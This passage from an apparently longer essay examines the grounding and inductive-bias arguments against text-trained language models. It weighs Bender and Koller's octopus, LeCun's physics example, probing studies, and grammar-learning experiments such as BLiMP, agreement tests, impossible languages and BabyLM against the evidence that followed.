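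Harnad proposed neural networks as the part of the system that would learn the features. But his problem applies to any system without senses, including a network trained only on text. The zebra example suggests a limit to the problem. Once a learner has grounded some words, it can learn many of the others from text, so how serious the problem is depends largely on how many words require direct contact with the world.

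### The octopus

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, brought the argument to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Form is anything one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation

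M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to achieve by speaking. M contains each pair (e, i) such that a speaker can use e to convey i. To understand e is to recover i from it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. Intents can also concern abstract things, such as bank accounts. Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays the same from one use to the next, and Bender and Koller hold that this too must connect language to something outside it.

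A language model is trained on many expressions but on none of the communicative intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn the relation between the two, and that more text would not help. For example, people in a mirror image of our world, who say "left" for the side we call right, would write the same books as we do, including the remark that most people write with their right hand. A reader who had only the books could not work out which world they came from, or which side "left" refers to.

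Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

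O succeeds at small talk because the replies only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks B for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it notices that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails. B often answered those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends the same reply. A may accept it, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that O would fail at this point.

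Bender and Koller give two more examples besides the octopus. In one, a model that has seen all the Java code on GitHub, but never a program's inputs and outputs, is asked to run a program. In the other, a model that has seen English text and a pile of unlabelled photographs is asked to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They say both demands are absurd, and they think this shows what the training data lack. They also point out that English-learning infants can pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who plays with them, but not from Mandarin television. That is evidence about how infants learn from a small amount of speech, and it's hard to know how much it implies about a network trained on billions of words.

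### What a test could settle

Bender and Koller make a claim about meaning and a claim about performance, and the two have fared very differently.

The claim about meaning follows almost directly from the definition. If understanding means recovering something outside language, and nothing outside language enters the training, then high scores cannot show that the model understands. Bender and Koller apply this reasoning to translation systems that researchers had built from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to link them. They grant that their conclusion would seem doubtful if such systems ever matched ordinary translators, but suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding.

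When a model passes a test of understanding, a skeptic can always reply that the test did not measure understanding after all. In his essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), the language researcher Julian Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles meant to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose the challenge, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the challenge would not be the test they had thought it was. She was right about that test, which turned out to contain accidental clues, but Michael warns that someone who gives this answer every time has closed themselves off to all evidence. A 2022 survey asked researchers whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. They split almost evenly, and no one had designed an experiment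 that would have changed either side's view.

Bender and Koller maintain that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it cannot connect what it writes to the world. Searle never made this claim about performance, and allowed the man in the room to give perfect answers. Bender and Koller argue that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system that doesn't grasp meaning can only memorize replies. A network that had learned a general procedure, such as how to add, would not need to store every sum.

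Michael thinks readers took the octopus too literally. Bender wrote in the online discussion at the conference that the point was what O's input lacked, not whether O could fool A. However, Koller agreed in the same discussion that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a learner that had only seen form. Even this is a weak prediction, since it requires only that there be some test the system fails, so no number of passed tests can refute it.

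### "Three plus five equals"

The paper's appendices report the results of prompts that Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 in December 2019. They used a version with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest. Appendix A uses the bear example. GPT-2's suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and placing the sticks over one's head. In Appendix B they had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They conclude that the sum is "beyond the current capability of GPT-2" and, they would argue, of any pure language model.

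The appendix presents arithmetic as an external world into which a system must interpret language, and the paper argues that language models cannot do this in principle. The natural reading of the sentence is therefore that no pure language model would manage it at any size, though the word "current" could limit the claim to the models of 2020.

On either reading, the claim was already wrong when Bender and Koller presented it in July 2020. OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in May. With a few worked examples in its prompt, the largest GPT-3 got two-digit additions right every time and three-digit additions right about 80 percent of the time, but fewer than 10 percent of five-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the three-digit sums and found under 1 percent of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers.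 It was also a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. Gwern then tried their own prompts on it and, as Michael reports, it got the arithmetic right.

Michael argues that GPT-2 did poorly because it was not asked to do arithmetic. A language model continues a text in a plausible way, and web text that starts "Three plus five equals" need not continue with a correct sum. GPT-2's continuations read like fiction, and one has characters called Elsa and Olaf. Even a network that could add might not do so with such a prompt. GPT-2 was probably bad at addition anyway, but five completions of a bare phrase were not a good test of that.

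Arithmetic was also an odd test of grounding. Written sums constrain one another, so a learner can work out from a large number of them that 3 + 5 is 8 without seeing eight objects. If arithmetic counts as an external world, text alone gave GPT-3 some access to it.

Language models took a little longer to handle the bear question. In 2020, Gwern got reasonable-sounding advice from GPT-3, but only after some coaxing. Michael thought this partly supported Bender and Koller's point, since someone running from a bear needs a companion who helps without coaxing. He added that they had in mind the ability to devise a new solution to a new problem, not to roughly recall the National Park Service's advice on bears. ChatGPT and its successors answer the question sensibly without coaxing and will discuss the design of a coconut catapult at length. The octopus was supposed to be unable to do this, though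 these systems had been trained on more than text prediction.

### An object on a table

Yann LeCun made a similar claim about everyday physics. In *Yann LeCun*, an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He argued that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, so no model trained on text would learn it, however large.

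This argument concerns what the world's text contains, not how meaning is defined, so evidence can count against it. It has some basis, because people tend to write about the unusual and leave out the obvious, a habit researchers call reporting bias. "Black sheep," for example, is a common phrase because most sheep are white. But text may still contain traces of a fact that nobody states. People write about drinks spilled when someone bumps a table, trains that carry their passengers' luggage, and the trick of pulling a tablecloth out from under the dishes, which is only a trick because the dishes normally move. Learning the rule behind such passages would help a model predict how they continue.

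When LeCun spoke, the behavior of language models seemed to support him. The statistics blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reproduces a test by a writer named Smith, who asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. It first answered that there was nothing to worry about, and on later tries answered yes, no, and that it depended on whether he had a TV. Smith concluded that such programs "literally do not know what any of the words in the question mean", which was a fair description of GPT-3.

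A year later, in 2023, GPT-4 easily answered questions like LeCun's. That is strong evidence against the prediction people took from his example, that language models would stay ignorant of everyday physics. It is weaker evidence against what LeCun literally claimed, because GPT-4 could accept images, people had rated its answers during training, and his example was by then on the web. A careful test would put many rewordings of the question to a model trained only on text from before the interview.

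In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained until the heat death of the universe. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) quotes this as one extreme of the debate. Researchers at the other extreme thought the models already understood a wide range of concepts.

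### What text-only networks represent

A model's answers alone can't show whether it has learned anything like the structure of the world, so several groups looked inside networks trained without images. They usually used a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a fact, such as a place's latitude, from the network's internal numbers.

The cleanest experiment used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li of Harvard and his colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games, each written only as a list of moves. They never showed it a board or told it the rules. The moves were random legal ones, so there was no strategy to learn. After training, the network's top guess for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To check that it had not memorized the games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games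 that began with it. On those games, its top guess was illegal 0.02 percent of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for probes on a network with random weights. Because a probe can find information that the network never uses, Li and colleagues also altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc with its colour changed, then checked which moves the network predicted as legal. The moves mostly matched the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The network was therefore using something like a board to choose its moves.

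Their best probes were small neural networks, while simple linear probes did badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the linear probes did badly because Li's group had trained them to label discs black or white, as a human spectator would. The Othello network instead tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe finds this easily.

Similar results exist for language, although English text does not determine the world as completely as a list of Othello moves determines the board. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how language models represent colour words with a standard map of human colour perception, in which similar-looking colours lie close together. The two arrangements matched significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. So a network trained only on text tends to place orange between red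 and yellow.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a few examples could connect this structure to the world. They drew small grids in text characters, showed models what "left" meant in them, and asked about words they had not taught, such as "right". They did the same with colours, written as numerical codes. Small models struggled, but the largest GPT-3 model learned the words it was taught and several it was not. This bears directly on the mirror world. A model can learn from text alone that "right" is the opposite of "left", but not which side "left" refers to, so a few examples may settle the rest, as with Harnad's zebra.

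Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) gave nearly 40,000 place names to Llama 2, a family of text models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. On names the probe had not seen, predictions from the 70-billion-parameter model had an R² of about 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For the year in which historical figures died, R² was about 0.84. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Text contains information about geography because, for example, writers mention Lyon alongside Geneva more often than alongside Perth, and arranging places roughly as they are on a map helps a model predict such sentences.

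### How much a probe can show

Bender and Koller answered such findings in advance. They accept that networks capture similarity between words, and that this similarity partly reflects meaning. But by their argument, colour words arranged like the space of perceived colours are still just words, and somebody who knows what colours look like must match them to the colours. Likewise, the probe in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment learned from thousands of true coordinates that came from outside the text.

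Experiments can partly settle whether such matching always needs outside help. Computer programs can match the words of two languages without a dictionary by finding the rotation that best fits one set of word vectors onto the other. If the same could be done for words and images, a system could solve Bender and Koller's puzzle of the unlabelled photographs, and their claim that the data lack the necessary information would be false. The system would still need the photographs, because a model with only text has nothing to match its words against. The mirror world also shows that some matching problems have two equally good answers.

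Another worry is that a network can score almost perfectly without a coherent model of its world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis. Its next turn was almost always legal, but the street map implied by its behaviour contained streets that don't exist. When they closed 1 percent of the streets and made the network find detours, the share of valid routes dropped from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Othello-GPT may be similar, since later analysis suggested that it works out the board from many local rules of thumb. Networks evidently represent some of the world's structure, but accurate answers are weak evidence of how much.

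### A proof about assertions

William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues (2021) used a proof to study what a learner could work out from text in the best case. Some text reveals facts about meaning. For example, a programmer who writes a test asserting that two expressions are equal tells every reader that they have the same value. Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that can pick any two expressions and a context and find out whether the expressions are equal there, but never learns their values. The learner succeeds if it can represent each expression so that two expressions have the same representation exactly when they have the same meaning. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. It is less than Bender and Koller require, because the representations need not connect to anything outside the text.

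If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can succeed with a simple method. To represent an expression e, it goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order, asks whether each equals e, and uses the first that does. Expressions with the same value therefore get the same representation.

The proof of failure concerns languages in which an expression's value can depend on context, as a variable's does in a program. Suppose one expression is always true, while another is true only when the variable n is below some huge limit. They mean different things, but they agree in every context the learner is likely to check. The learner can check only finitely many contexts before answering, and the limit can always be larger than any value it has tried. For some classes of such languages, no program can always tell whether two expressions mean the same thing, however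 long it runs.

In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, Moore (2022) cites this work as a reason to think that text is not enough. But the theorem requires representations that are right in every case, and people don't meet that standard either. Nobody can always tell whether two computer programs do the same thing, yet programmers understand programs. The theorem's setting also differs from practice, since real models don't choose their questions and real text contains much more than assertions of equality. A proof that perfect emulation is sometimes impossible leaves open how good an imperfect emulator can become, which is what forecasters of AI progress would want to know.

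Moore thought that enough data and parameters would in theory produce a model that nobody could tell from a person over a wire, but he doubted that anyone would pay for it. He extrapolated from Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, and estimated that perfect scores on a set of English benchmarks would take about 4 trillion parameters, 2.59 × 10^26 operations and a billion dollars. He wrote that these figures "seem infeasible". By most estimates, laboratories passed that much computation within about three years, so he was wrong about the money rather than about grounding. Of those who doubted on these grounds, Moore came closest to giving a number that could be checked.

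### Borrowed reference

Another reply is that a model's words could refer to coconuts even though the model has never encountered one. Hilary Putnam pointed out in the 1970s that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that he still referred to elms when he said "elm", because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. Most people refer to Aristotle or quarks in the same way. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) extend this argument to language models, suggesting that a model's words may refer because they come from people who used them to refer, whether or not the model could pick out an elm.

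If this is right, Bender and Koller have the wrong theory of reference, and evidence about a model's internal states would matter little either way. But it is hard to say what makes a speaker a member of the community. Putnam intended to use "elm" as other speakers do, and someone who denies that a language model has intentions can say that it reproduces other people's words as a parrot or a photocopier would. The reply also wouldn't show that a model knows much about what it refers to, since a speaker can refer to elms in this sense while knowing almost nothing about them.

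Some philosophers divide meaning into how words connect to things and how they connect to each other, as when "aunt" implies "female" or "because" links a reason to what it explains. Text is full of evidence about the connections between words. On this view, the grounding argument applies only to the connection between words and things, so a model may have most of the meaning of "therefore" but little of the meaning of "coconut". That would explain why language models did so well so early on tasks that involve only words.

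### Models trained on more than text

Bender and Koller wrote that a machine could conceivably learn meaning if its text came with grounding data, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. They also conceded that some text contains its own grounding. Java code on GitHub, for example, includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. They thought a learner could use these tests only if its designers had equipped it to recognize them.

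The systems that followed GPT-3 were trained on large amounts of such data. For InstructGPT, a 2022 precursor to ChatGPT, OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, which gave the network some information about what people want when they make a request. GPT-4 and the models that followed it could take images as input. Developers also train reasoning models on problems where a program checks the answer or runs the code, so the network learns what its Java code does. The definition of a language model in *Climbing towards NLU* excludes systems trained in these ways, so the abilities of today's systems cannot refute the paper's main thesis.

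The definition still covers GPT-3 as OpenAI first released it, and the Llama 2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark probed. These pure language models could add, and their arrangements of colours and cities resembled the real ones, but they were unreliable on questions about stairs. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the later improvement came from images and human feedback and how much from more text and larger networks, because the laboratories changed all of them at once.

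For a forecaster in 2020, the argument had a gap. Even if text alone could never teach meaning, AI progress would stall for that reason only if developers kept to text alone or found it very hard to add anything else. Bender and Koller argued for neither, and they called adding perception and interaction an exciting avenue of research.

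## The argument from missing inductive biases

Bender and Koller objected to what the training text leaves out, but an older objection concerns the learner. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner must favour some rules over others to handle a new case. Machine-learning researchers call whatever causes this preference the learner's inductive bias. Many linguists and psychologists thought that people are born with biases that general-purpose neural networks lack.

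### Two rules for one set of questions

English questions are the standard example. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A learner who has heard many such pairs could settle on either of two rules:

- Move the first auxiliary verb (a verb such as "is", "can" or "does") to the front.
- Move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front.

Both rules fit every simple sentence, but they give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Linguists call the first-auxiliary rule linear because a learner can apply it by scanning the words from left to right. The main-clause rule is hierarchical because the learner must know that "the dog that is barking" is one phrase with a smaller clause inside it.

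Another million simple questions would not help the learner choose. A learner with no preferences could not handle the sentence about the barking dog, or any other sentence it had not already heard. So it makes no sense to ask how much a learner can learn from data alone. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, compare this to asking how close a runner can get to the finish line without saying where the runner started.

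Chomsky used the example for what linguists call the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Its premises are that children almost never hear questions like the one about the barking dog, but that every English-speaking child learns the main-clause rule. Chomsky concluded that children must come to language learning with a preference for hierarchical rules. In 1965 he wrote that the evidence available to children leaves "little hope" that a learner who knew nothing in advance about the general character of language could work out much of its structure.

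The premise about which rule children acquire is fairly secure. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama (1987) had children aged three to five put questions to a Jabba the Hutt doll, with prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The children made many mistakes, but never the one that comes from moving the first auxiliary. The premise about what children hear is less secure, and Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2002 that children do hear decisive examples. Even if both premises are true, they show only that children have some bias that leads to hierarchical rules. A general preference for simple grammars or an understanding of what the sentences mean might be enough. Chomsky's further claim that the bias is specific to language and unique to humans needs more support.

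### Physics, psychology and causes

Cognitive scientists made a similar argument about knowledge of the world. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman discussed Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between ice floes. A DeepMind neural network that had practised for the equivalent of about 38 days scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. Later networks did far better, but also after weeks of practice. A person can also change goals at once, for example if a friend challenges them to lose as quickly as possible, whereas the network would have to retrain.

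Lake and his co-authors explained the difference by what they called start-up software, which people have from early in life. Part of it is intuitive physics. Infants a few months old expect hidden objects to go on existing and solid objects not to pass through one another. Another part is intuitive psychology, which includes infants' expectation that people act to achieve goals. People also explain what they see by its causes. Someone who sees an unfamiliar handwritten character once can usually write it again, because they can work out which pen strokes made it.

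The paper leaves open whether children are born with this software or acquire it early, though readers often take the paper as an argument for innate knowledge. Lake and his co-authors doubted that a network without such software could learn as quickly or as flexibly as people do.

### Manning and LeCun

Researchers disagreed about how much innate structure neural networks needed. LeCun and Marcus debated the question in October 2017 at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, in an event titled *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*. LeCun expected general mechanisms for learning from the environment to matter most, while Marcus thought systems would remain limited without more built-in machinery. Neither was satisfied with existing networks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AI and Psychology Researchers Debate the Future of Deep Learning*, LeCun said that no existing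 technique could build representations of the world "anywhere near what we observe in animals and humans".

In February 2018 LeCun debated Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor trained as a linguist. The moderator, Abigail See (2018), reports in *deep learning structure and innate priors* that both thought networks needed some built-in structure. LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional network, has plenty of it, since it in effect assumes that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

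Manning called structure a "necessary good", while LeCun called it a "necessary evil". Manning argued that language puts phrases inside phrases, so networks for language should have a nested structure too, and that the right structure would let them learn more from less data. He complained that anyone with enough data and computation could succeed with simple, inefficient systems that did "glorified nearest neighbor learning", and that this had sent computational linguistics off track. LeCun said that every built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data, and that a network without it would do just as well after longer training. He guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years.

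According to The Gradient, most of the field sided with Manning, although networks with built-in linguistic structure were not getting the best results on many benchmarks. In 2022, about half of the language researchers in one survey still expected some important problems to require expert-designed biases.

Manning and LeCun were both describing a tradeoff between built-in structure and data. In 2020 a team at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which has far fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when both trained on 1.3 million images, which fits Manning's view, and better when both trained on 300 million, which fits LeCun's.

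### What the doubters expected

People took these arguments to support two predictions about networks that learn from text. One was that a general-purpose network would not learn grammar. Robert Berwick and his colleagues (2011) doubted that recurrent networks could ever do much better than bigram models, which predict each word only from the word before it. Martin Everaert and colleagues (2015) repeated the claim that statistical methods, without the right formal structure built in, could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?"

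The other prediction was that networks would need far more data than people. By itself, this is a weak reason to expect slow progress, because needing more data holds a company back only if it runs out of text or the money to process it.

### The keys to the cabinet

An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun is closer, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested whether recurrent networks could learn this rule. They called a misleading noun such as "cabinet" an attractor.

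They first trained a small network, with 50 hidden units, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. After training on about 121,500 examples from Wikipedia, it was wrong on only 0.83 percent of 1.21 million others. But most sentences are easy, and even a network that saw only the nouns was wrong less than 5 percent of the time. The hard sentences are more informative. With four attractors between subject and verb, the full network was wrong 17.6 percent of the time and the nouns-only network up to 84 percent.

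Linzen and colleagues then trained a similar network only to predict the next word, and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Errors rose to 6.78 percent overall, and on the hardest sentences the network did worse than chance. Suspecting that the network was too small, they tried a Google language model with 1.04 billion parameters, almost 2,000 times as many. On sentences with a single attractor, Google's model was wrong 28.5 percent of the time and the small one 32.6 percent. They concluded that predicting words is not enough to teach a network rules like verb agreement, and that networks need more direct training in grammar.

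This was about the best evidence in 2016 that scaling would not help with syntax, but it held up for less than two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski, Linzen and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict words in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. They then tested the networks on nonsense sentences with random content words, so that meaning gave no clue to the verb's form. The networks still predicted agreement reliably, and in Italian they came close to human performance. They did worse on the nonsense than on real sentences, but *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) notes that the drop was smaller than one would expect if the networks had relied on meaning alone.

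Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues (2018) went back to the 2016 test and found that recurrent language models could pass it if they had enough capacity, which a network with 50 units did not. Google's model was large enough, but it had been trained on news and the test came from Wikipedia, which may account for some of its errors.

### Pairs of sentences

Chomsky argued in 1957 that no statistical model could tell "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, since neither had ever occurred in English. Fernando Pereira showed in 2000 that a simple statistical model, trained on newspaper text, gave the grammatical version about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

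But probability and grammaticality are still different. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^-49 but gives the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" only 2^-55, because its words are rarer. Researchers therefore compare nearly identical sentences, such as "Betsy is eager to sleep" and "Betsy is easy to sleep". If a model usually gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, it has learned something about the rule that separates them.

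The largest early collection of such pairs is BLiMP, published in 2020, with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 contrasts. Guessing scores 50 percent. A model that counts five-word sequences scored about 61 percent, a recurrent network about 70, and GPT-2 about 80. Individual people chose the expected sentence about 89 percent of the time.

Warstadt's *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition* describes how these scores grow with the amount of training text. He and his colleagues trained Transformers on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The models needed only about 10 million words to learn agreement. Their scores on long-distance questions, which Everaert and colleagues thought statistics could not handle, were still improving at a billion words.

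### Zebras and yaks

The rule for questions was a harder test. For *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) wrote a miniature English with 75 words and trained networks either to copy a sentence or to turn it into a question. Every training question fitted both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule. They then tested the networks on sentences such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". A network that has learned the first-auxiliary rule starts the question with "Don't", and one that has learned the main-clause rule starts it with "Do".

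A network might learn the main-clause rule for some accidental reason, so McCoy and colleagues added a second task, putting sentences into the present tense. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", a network that follows sentence structure writes "swims", while one that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun writes "swim". The table gives the median percentage, over 100 training runs, of test sentences on which each network made the hierarchical choice. Attention lets a network look back at every word of its input.

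| Network | Questions | Present tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2 | 4 |
| GRU, no attention | 1 | 4 |
| GRU with attention by position | 78 | 0 |
| Simple recurrent network with attention by content | 64 | 0 |
| LSTM designed to favour hierarchy | 5 | 5 |
| Network wired to follow the correct parse of each sentence | 99 | 94 |

Only the network built to follow each sentence's parse preferred hierarchical rules on both tasks. Bracketing the phrases in the input was not enough, and a tree-shaped network given the wrong trees did no better than an ordinary one. The simple recurrent network with content-based attention made the hierarchical choice between 17 and 90 percent of the time, depending only on its random initial weights and the order of its training examples. McCoy and colleagues concluded that people's preference for hierarchical rules probably requires some explicit use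 of syntactic structure.

But their follow-up shows how a general network can avoid the problem. When the training data included examples that distinguished between the rules, an ordinary recurrent network learned whichever rule those examples supported and chose the right first word every time.

A language model trained on a lot of ordinary text would be expected to learn the main-clause rule, because the text contains decisive examples of it. Warstadt and his colleagues filtered out 99 percent of this direct evidence, which removed 1.7 percent of the text, and trained 48 Transformers with and without the filter. Filtering slightly harmed models trained on written text and did not harm those trained on speech. Models could learn the rule without direct evidence, although only in the best case. Warstadt attributes this to indirect evidence from the rest of the language. For example, speakers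 can replace "the dog that is barking" with "it", which suggests that the words form a unit.

Warstadt's group also found that models can learn the bias from data. The group gave trained models an ambiguous task that they could solve using either a grammatical feature or a superficial one, such as a word's position. Models trained on up to a billion words relied mostly on the superficial feature, while RoBERTa, a Transformer from Facebook trained on about 30 billion words, relied on the two equally.

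The training task also seems to matter. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on text in which every verb was next to its subject. Those trained to predict the next word still made verbs agree with distant subjects, while those trained to convert one sentence into another, as McCoy's networks were, often failed to generalize hierarchically. Linzen and colleagues had thought in 2016 that next-word prediction was too weak a training signal, but it worked unusually well.

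### Languages nobody speaks

By 2023 language models clearly wrote grammatical English, and the Chomskyan objection had changed. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that such models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". On this view a network would learn English and a language no child could learn just as readily, so we can learn nothing about people from its success with English. Anyone who argues this way concedes that networks can learn English, which Berwick and Everaert had disputed.

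Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the new claim in *Mission*. They distorted a corpus of English in more than ten ways. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order. In others they reversed the words, or moved the marker for singular or plural four words past the verb, a rule that requires counting. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch five times on each version and compared perplexities on 10,000 test sentences.

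Reversing a sentence, or shuffling it in a fixed way, destroys no information, so an ideal predictor would do equally well on the distorted version. If a real network does worse, the difference comes from its biases. This reasoning doesn't apply to random shuffling, which does destroy information. The networks learned English faster than the impossible versions and reached lower perplexities on it, with clear gaps after about 500 training steps. Networks trained on normal verb marking also assigned higher surprisal to violations than networks trained on the counting rules.

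Others have disputed the result. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that Kallini's networks learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla repeated the method with nine languages and six distortions. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Perplexity also varied much more between languages than between a language and its distorted versions.

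*Anything Goes?* (2025) reports mixed results. Networks tend to learn real languages better, but Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much lower loss for English (0.83) than for two distorted versions of it (1.63 and 1.81), but from a single training run of under 200 steps for each.

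A small GPT-2 may well have a weak preference for real languages over distorted ones, depending on the distortion. It's hard to know how much that matters, because people's ability to learn the distorted languages has been so poorly measured. Futrell and Mahowald found little evidence that people are unable to learn these supposedly impossible languages. In one study, German speakers learned real and distorted rules of Italian and Japanese equally accurately, though their brain activity differed. Another study tested five people, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages and four linguistics students.

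### A child's ration of words

The prediction about data has held up far better. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion, which is more than 100,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard. In *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025) found no built-in biases about grammar in Meta's account of that training. The large laboratories had made the tradeoff LeCun favored, using more text in place of built-in structure.

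Models may not need this much text to learn grammar. In 2023, Warstadt and others started a contest called BabyLM to find out how little text is enough. Entrants train models on a fixed collection of 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, much of it transcribed speech. The organizers then test the models on grammar and on ordinary language tasks.

- The 2023 winner, a modified Transformer from the University of Oslo, scored about 85 percent on BLiMP. Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored about the same. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, mostly without success.
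- In 2024 the best entry mixed next-word prediction with filling in blanks. No entry beat the organizers' own models on the track that combined text with images. Scores rose strongly with the amount of computation spent on training, even though the text was fixed.
- The 2025 round added a track in which the network could learn by interacting with a teacher model.

A network without built-in grammar can get near-human scores on a broad grammar test after training on about as many words as a child hears. That is strong evidence against the claim that networks need billions of words to learn any grammar. Unlike a child, though, the winning networks went through the same text hundreds of times, and the text included books and Wikipedia. When Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained networks on about 10 million words of actual speech to children, their behavior fit the incorrect first-auxiliary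 rule better than the correct one. Networks also did worse on world knowledge than on grammar. The 2024 winner scored below 60 percent on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50, as Lake and colleagues might have expected.

### Two readings

Futrell and Mahowald think these results should change linguistics, although they accept that every learner needs a bias. They think it was a mistake to assume that a bias must work by forbidding hypotheses. Linguists reasoned that a learner able to represent every pattern would choose badly among them, so children must be unable to represent most patterns. Statisticians reasoned similarly about overfitting, in which a flexible model memorizes its training data and then fails on new data.

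Experiments in the late 2010s contradicted the expectation that networks large enough to memorize their training data would generalize poorly. As networks grow, their error on new data first falls, then rises as they begin to memorize, and then, in many settings, falls again once they are much larger than memorizing requires. Very large networks can represent almost anything but tend to settle on simple solutions, which amounts to a soft inductive bias. On this reading, Universal Grammar may still exist but is no longer logically necessary.

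Futrell and Mahowald concede that models use orders of magnitude more text than children, and that a form of Chomsky's argument therefore survives. But they deny that innate grammar is the likely explanation of the gap. Networks with built-in syntactic structure do learn from somewhat less text, but they still need far more than children do, and linguists have not produced a rival system that learns a language in practice.

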